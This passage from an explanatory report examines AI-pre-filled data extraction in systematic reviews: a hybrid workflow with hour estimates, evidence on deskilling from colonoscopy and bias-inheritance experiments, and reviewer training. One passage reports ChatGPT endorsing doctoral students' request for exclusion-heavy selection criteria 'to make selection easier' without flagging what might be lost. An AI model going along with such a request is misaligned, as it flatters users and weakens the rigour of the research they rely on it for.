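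| 3. Leaves the six outcome fields blank in every trial, and has two people fill them in independently | **Direct evidence.** In trials of data extraction, this left slightly fewer errors than verification. |
| 4. Reveals the machine's answers for those fields afterwards, and reopens the paper if any of the three answers differ | **Borrowed evidence, with mixed results.** It comes from radiology and mock criminal cases. The rule about reopening the paper is untested. |
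| 5. Compares each paper with the protocol's list to find missing results | **Indirect evidence.** A language model found more omissions when it worked from the source. |
| 6. Lets the machine fill in the other 24 fields in the remaining 35 trials, and has one person check them with links that open whole tables | **Direct evidence for the method.** Live reviews ended up with data at least as accurate as human-only extraction. The links are a convenience. |
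| 7. Plants about 40 errors in the machine-filled fields and removes them afterwards | **Borrowed evidence.** It comes mainly from airport security. |

The five trials in step 2 contain 150 entries. If the machine is wrong in 5% of them, the team will see only seven or eight errors, too few to estimate its error rate reliably. But if the machine gets the same field wrong in four of the five trials, the team should leave that field blank as well.

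The workflow takes much longer than approving a pre-filled form. Suppose extracting a field takes two minutes, checking one takes 30 seconds, and looking for missing results takes 15 minutes per paper.

| Task | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| Two people extract six outcome fields from 40 trials | 16 |
| Two people extract the other 24 fields from the first five trials | 8 |
| One person looks for missing results in 40 papers | 10 |
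| One person checks 24 machine-filled fields in 35 trials | 7 |
| **Total** | **41** |

Two people extracting all 30 fields independently would need 80 hours, while one person checking a fully pre-filled form would need 10. These figures leave out the time for settling disagreements and for planting and removing errors, so the real saving over independent dual extraction would be less than 39 hours.

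A team with less time should drop the second look in step 4 before the blank fields in step 3, because the evidence for independent extraction comes from extraction tasks. It could also shorten step 6 by checking only the descriptive fields that affect the review's conclusions, as long as it reports the rest as unchecked machine output.

The team could then write in the template's space for human oversight: "Two people extracted all outcome data before seeing the AI's answers. One person checked the other fields and corrected 30 of 40 planted errors."

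## What happens to the skills of reviewers who learn with pre-filled forms

The workflow for the 40 back pain trials needs people who can work out a standard deviation without the machine. Filling in empty forms is one way to learn how. If machines fill in most forms, new reviewers will get less practice, and it is unclear how much skill they will lose or fail to gain.

### The knowledge needed to correct an entry

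Learners who fill in an empty form have to practise several kinds of judgment, such as choosing the right set of patients, recognising a standard error, and noticing when investigators measured an outcome but never reported it.

Correcting a machine's entry takes the same knowledge. If the back pain form already has 2.9 as the standard deviation, an experienced extractor may doubt that number before reading the footnote. A standard deviation of 2.9 would mean that about two-thirds of the exercise group had pain scores between 35.3 and 41.1 on a 100-point scale, and people with back pain usually vary far more than that. The extractor then looks for an explanation and finds the footnote about standard errors.

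A novice who doesn't know the difference between a standard error and a standard deviation could read the same table and footnote and still accept 2.9. Telling them to be more careful wouldn't help. Sánchez describes a similar problem in medicine, where gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

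Learners also pick up search habits. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, notes that a careful analyst reads the supplementary files, follows links to data repositories and compares other versions of the study, such as a dissertation. Someone who has only checked forms filled in from a single PDF may not know to look for these sources. Macnamara also warns that relying on AI may weaken people's unaided skills, along with their ability to detect the AI's errors.

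Experienced reviewers who stop extracting data might lose the skill, while most novices risk never acquiring it. Researchers can measure a loss by testing the same people before and after they use AI, but they need a comparison group that learned without AI to find out whether novices have failed to learn the skill. Novices may also find the problem harder to notice in themselves, because they can't remember doing the task better.

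### Ten doctoral students and a day with ChatGPT

No published study appears to have followed novice reviewers over time to see whether AI help changed what they could later do alone. The closest is *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (Ribeiro and Hida, 2026), which describes one day of teaching. Ten doctoral students in software engineering piloted systematic reviews in three groups. Each group was supposed to do every stage by hand and then repeat it with ChatGPT, but students sometimes went straight to ChatGPT, and some screened studies with it before screening any themselves.

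In some requests the students kept control of the decision, such as when they asked for comments on a topic they had chosen, but in others they left the decision to ChatGPT. One group asked for selection criteria with more exclusions than inclusions, "to make selection easier". ChatGPT endorsed this as a way to simplify screening, and the group recorded no discussion of the relevant studies this might exclude. Another group asked ChatGPT to screen all 164 records in a spreadsheet, but it could not open the file. In some conversations, the students moved from one stage to the next by typing little more than "proceed".

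ChatGPT also gave the students useful advice, of the kind a good supervisor might give. When one group wanted to ask about "the state of the art" of AI in managing people, it replied that this was hard to turn into a workable question and suggested asking which topics, contexts and patterns of use the studies reported.

Ribeiro and Hida concluded that AI made it easier for students to get started but encouraged them to delegate too much and check the output superficially. The schedule was probably part of the reason, since the students had seven hours for work that normally takes months. Only some groups began extracting data, and nobody scored the students' decisions or tested their skills later. The study is good evidence that even doctoral students will let a chatbot make methodological decisions for them, but it can't show whether they would have learned more without it.

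### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

The best-known evidence on skills after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around a suspicious area on the screen. Researchers measure skill by the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

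*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) covered six newly trained doctors, three of whom had trained with AI, and examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after finishing training.

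| Study | Doctors | Detection rates without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% before AI arrived, 22.4% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% before AI, 27.2% after its removal |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% before AI, 36.3% after its removal |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if trained without |

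The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 mm, while the others count adenomas, so the rates are comparable only within each study.

The Polish doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so their results concern the loss of an existing skill. Their adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, the rate fell in all the centres, although the size of the fall varied greatly. The proportion of patients who were women also fell, from 62% before AI to 55% afterwards. Doctors find more adenomas in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate.

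Other explanations are harder to rule out. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the examination. It is also unclear whether the researchers randomly assigned all the later patients to colonoscopy without AI. If doctors had some choice, they might have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Sánchez adds that the study covered only three months before and three months after AI was introduced, so seasonal changes could have affected the results.

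The Norwegian trial found no clear loss or gain in skill after doctors stopped using AI. Its result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

The trial provides only limited evidence about novices. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies while they had AI, up from 31.9% in the first phase. After the AI was removed, their rate fell to 36.3%, and the gain over the first phase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). That interval is wide enough to include a sizeable loss or gain. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The group had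 also had about 17 months of extra practice by then. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so we can't tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had already learned the basics. The Polish training study by Orzeszko and colleagues is a more direct test of learning with AI from the start. The AI-trained doctors found more adenomas and took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although 38% of the withdrawal times were missing. The researchers suggest that these doctors had learned to look more thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training.

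This is encouraging, but the study compared three doctors with three others and did not assign them at random. The confidence interval for the 5.3-point difference (2.9 to 7.6) is based on the 6,000 patients as the sample, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty that comes from comparing so few doctors. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed the other three, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20.

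The software also differs from a pre-filled form in that it only marks a place on the screen. The doctor decides whether there is a polyp, and a pathologist can later examine the tissue. A pre-filled form supplies the answer, and the checker may never learn whether it was right. A form that highlighted the results table but left the field empty would be closer to what the trainees had, though Macnamara cautions that even highlighting may draw people's attention away from the rest of the paper.

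### Repeating the machine's error without the machine

People might also learn a mistake that a machine makes repeatedly. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark than light cells was positive, and for the other half it was negative. A supposed AI labelled most images correctly but always mislabelled those with 40% dark cells.

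In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The next two experiments, each with almost 200 people recruited online, tested what happened when the AI's labels disappeared. These were the error rates on the critical images:

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
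|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its error after they stopped using it. In the third experiment, they made it nearly as often as people who could still see the AI's wrong labels. The error also spread to new images that the rule could not classify because they had equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had started with the AI put an average of 3.72 of five such images in the category to which the AI had wrongly assigned earlier images, compared with 2.65 for those who had started without it.

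Many people had noticed that the AI made mistakes, including about 81% of participants in the third experiment. In that experiment, errors did not fall steadily during the unaided phase, which counts against an explanation Vicente and Matute considered, that people just needed time to start thinking for themselves again.

Something similar could happen in extraction. Suppose a tool always enters standard errors as standard deviations. After checking 30 of its forms, a novice might conclude that the number in brackets belongs in the standard deviation box, and put it there when filling in an empty form. This would be most likely when a table doesn't explain what the numbers in brackets are, as with the ambiguous images.

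The analogy is limited because the participants were applying a rule they had just learned, while a reviewer can look up what a standard error is. The unaided phase also followed soon after the first, so the experiments can't show whether the error lasts for days or months.

The group in the last row of the table started without AI and classified the images almost perfectly, but then followed the AI's wrong labels as often as everyone else. This suggests that starting without AI may not protect novices from accepting wrong labels. However, the group never went back to working alone, so early practice might still have protected its unaided skill. The group also practiced on only forty easy images, which is much less preparation than several weeks of extracting data.

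### How much extraction experience helps

There is some evidence that people learn little from extracting data by hand, in which case pre-filled forms would do less harm to learning. In an experiment in late 2006, people with minimal, moderate or substantial review experience extracted data from three studies of insomnia treatment. The three groups' error rates were all between 28.3% and 31.2%, and their meta-analyses did not differ significantly in accuracy. The least experienced people seemed to take the longest.

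*Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?* (E, Saldanha and colleagues) compared people who had written at least three published reviews with people who had written fewer. The more experienced group made errors in 19% of items and the less experienced group in 21%. But for outcome data, the more experienced group had about half the odds of an error (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.34 to 0.82). If the less experienced group got half of the outcome items wrong, for example, that ratio would mean the more experienced group got about 35% wrong. The more experienced group may have done worse on participants' characteristics at the start of a trial.

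E and colleagues concluded that experience matters, while a later report of the same data concluded that it matters little. The average supports the later report, but a benefit from experience in outcome data is still worth having because those figures go into a meta-analysis. In the outcome data, omissions were more common than wrong values (45% against 5%). The participants started with empty forms, so pre-filling cannot explain the omissions.

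The number of reviews someone has published doesn't show whether anyone told them which entries were wrong, and a person can repeat an undetected error for years. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, students with some review experience did better than those with none. Perhaps people learn a good deal from their first review and much less from the next ten. These results cast doubt on the value of hundreds of hours of copying, but not on the value of extracting a few papers and then seeing the correct answers.

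AI might provide some of that teaching. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done badly at first gained the most. But the students who got worse, like those who improved, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they apparently couldn't tell good influence from bad.

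The exercise also measured only how well students diagnosed that case with help, not whether they could diagnose the next patient alone. An AI teacher can also be wrong. Sánchez describes a test in which experts reviewed GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases and judged 56.0% good enough for teaching and 15.8% inadequate. Newer models should do better, but a learner would have trouble spotting the remaining errors. It would be safer to have the AI explain answers that experienced reviewers have already confirmed.

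Novices can reasonably learn to check pre-filled sample sizes from clearly labelled tables, since copying 200 numbers by hand teaches very little. For standard deviations and missing outcomes, they probably need to learn extraction first, even if most reviewers will soon be checking rather than extracting, because a person who can't extract those data can't check them reliably.

### Practice on empty forms and known errors

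Research on training reviewers is sparse. Ahern, Adedeji and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Experience in Study Selection (TESS)*, found no studies of training for novice screeners, but they did find some on training people to judge the quality of studies. In one, 14 doctoral students had two hours of training with a practice exercise, and 43% then matched the experts on seven of nine criteria.

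Another study compared two ways of teaching students to assess risk of bias. All the students attended a one-hour lecture. Some then got reading material, while others got instructions from an experienced reviewer, assessed ten practice studies and discussed their answers with the reviewer. The second group's judgments agreed more, both with one another and between groups. Training has not helped in every study, but this one suggests that following a lecture with practice and discussion works better than following it with reading.

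Ahern and colleagues are running a pilot trial with 12 students who have never worked on a review. Each will screen 219 abstracts, of which 44 belong in the next stage. Half of the training sessions include ten worked examples from the same topic, while the others cover reviews more generally. After each vote, the software shows whether the student agrees with an earlier screener, who is either a novice or moderately experienced. Students can't change their votes after seeing this feedback, so they can't copy the earlier screener.

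The published protocol has no results yet, and 12 students are too few to show whether the training works. It also has only one earlier screener at each level of experience, so that person's habits could matter more than their experience. Still, a team could easily adapt the method to AI by having novices vote first and then showing them the correct decision beside the machine's.

For data extraction, a short course could use ten published trials whose correct entries two experienced people have already agreed on.

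1. The novice extracts five trials on empty forms. After each one, they see the correct entries and discuss their mistakes with a supervisor.
2. They check pre-filled forms for the other five trials. The supervisor has mixed correct entries with wrong ones and missing rows, copied from mistakes that the machine really makes.
3. After submitting each form, they see which errors they missed and which correct entries they spoiled.

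Nobody appears to have tested this course. Research on risk of bias gives some support to the discussion in step 1, but Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests that unaided practice alone won't stop people from following a wrong suggestion later. The novice therefore also needs to practise on the machine's errors.

The evidence for step 2 is indirect. In Skitka's flight simulator, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In Becker and colleagues' search experiments, planted targets mainly helped people find other targets of the same kind. The practice forms should therefore include every common type of error, especially missing rows. A general course on AI probably won't be enough, since wrong advice still misled physicians who had 20 hours of AI training in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

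On a real review, a supervisor could do as Ribeiro and Hida suggest and keep three records of each decision: the student's own version, the AI's version, and the final answer with the student's reason for choosing it. This takes extra time, but it shows whether a student who entered 21.3 later changed it to the AI's 2.9.

A few months later, the team could test the novice on some empty fields and some wrong entries of similar difficulty. These invented results for standard deviations would call for different responses:

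| Empty fields filled in correctly | Wrong entries caught | What the novice probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | Occasional practice |
| 85% | 40% | More practice at checking |
| 45% | 40% | To learn how to extract the value |

Researchers could use the same test to find out whether pre-filled forms stop people from learning. They would randomly assign novices to learn on empty or pre-filled forms, give both groups the same feedback and hours of practice, and later test everyone on both tasks.

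A review team can give its novices some unaided practice without waiting for that trial. At two minutes a field, extracting data from five trials with 30 fields each takes about five hours, or perhaps ten for a slow beginner. The example workflow for 40 trials saves up to 39 hours compared with independent dual extraction.
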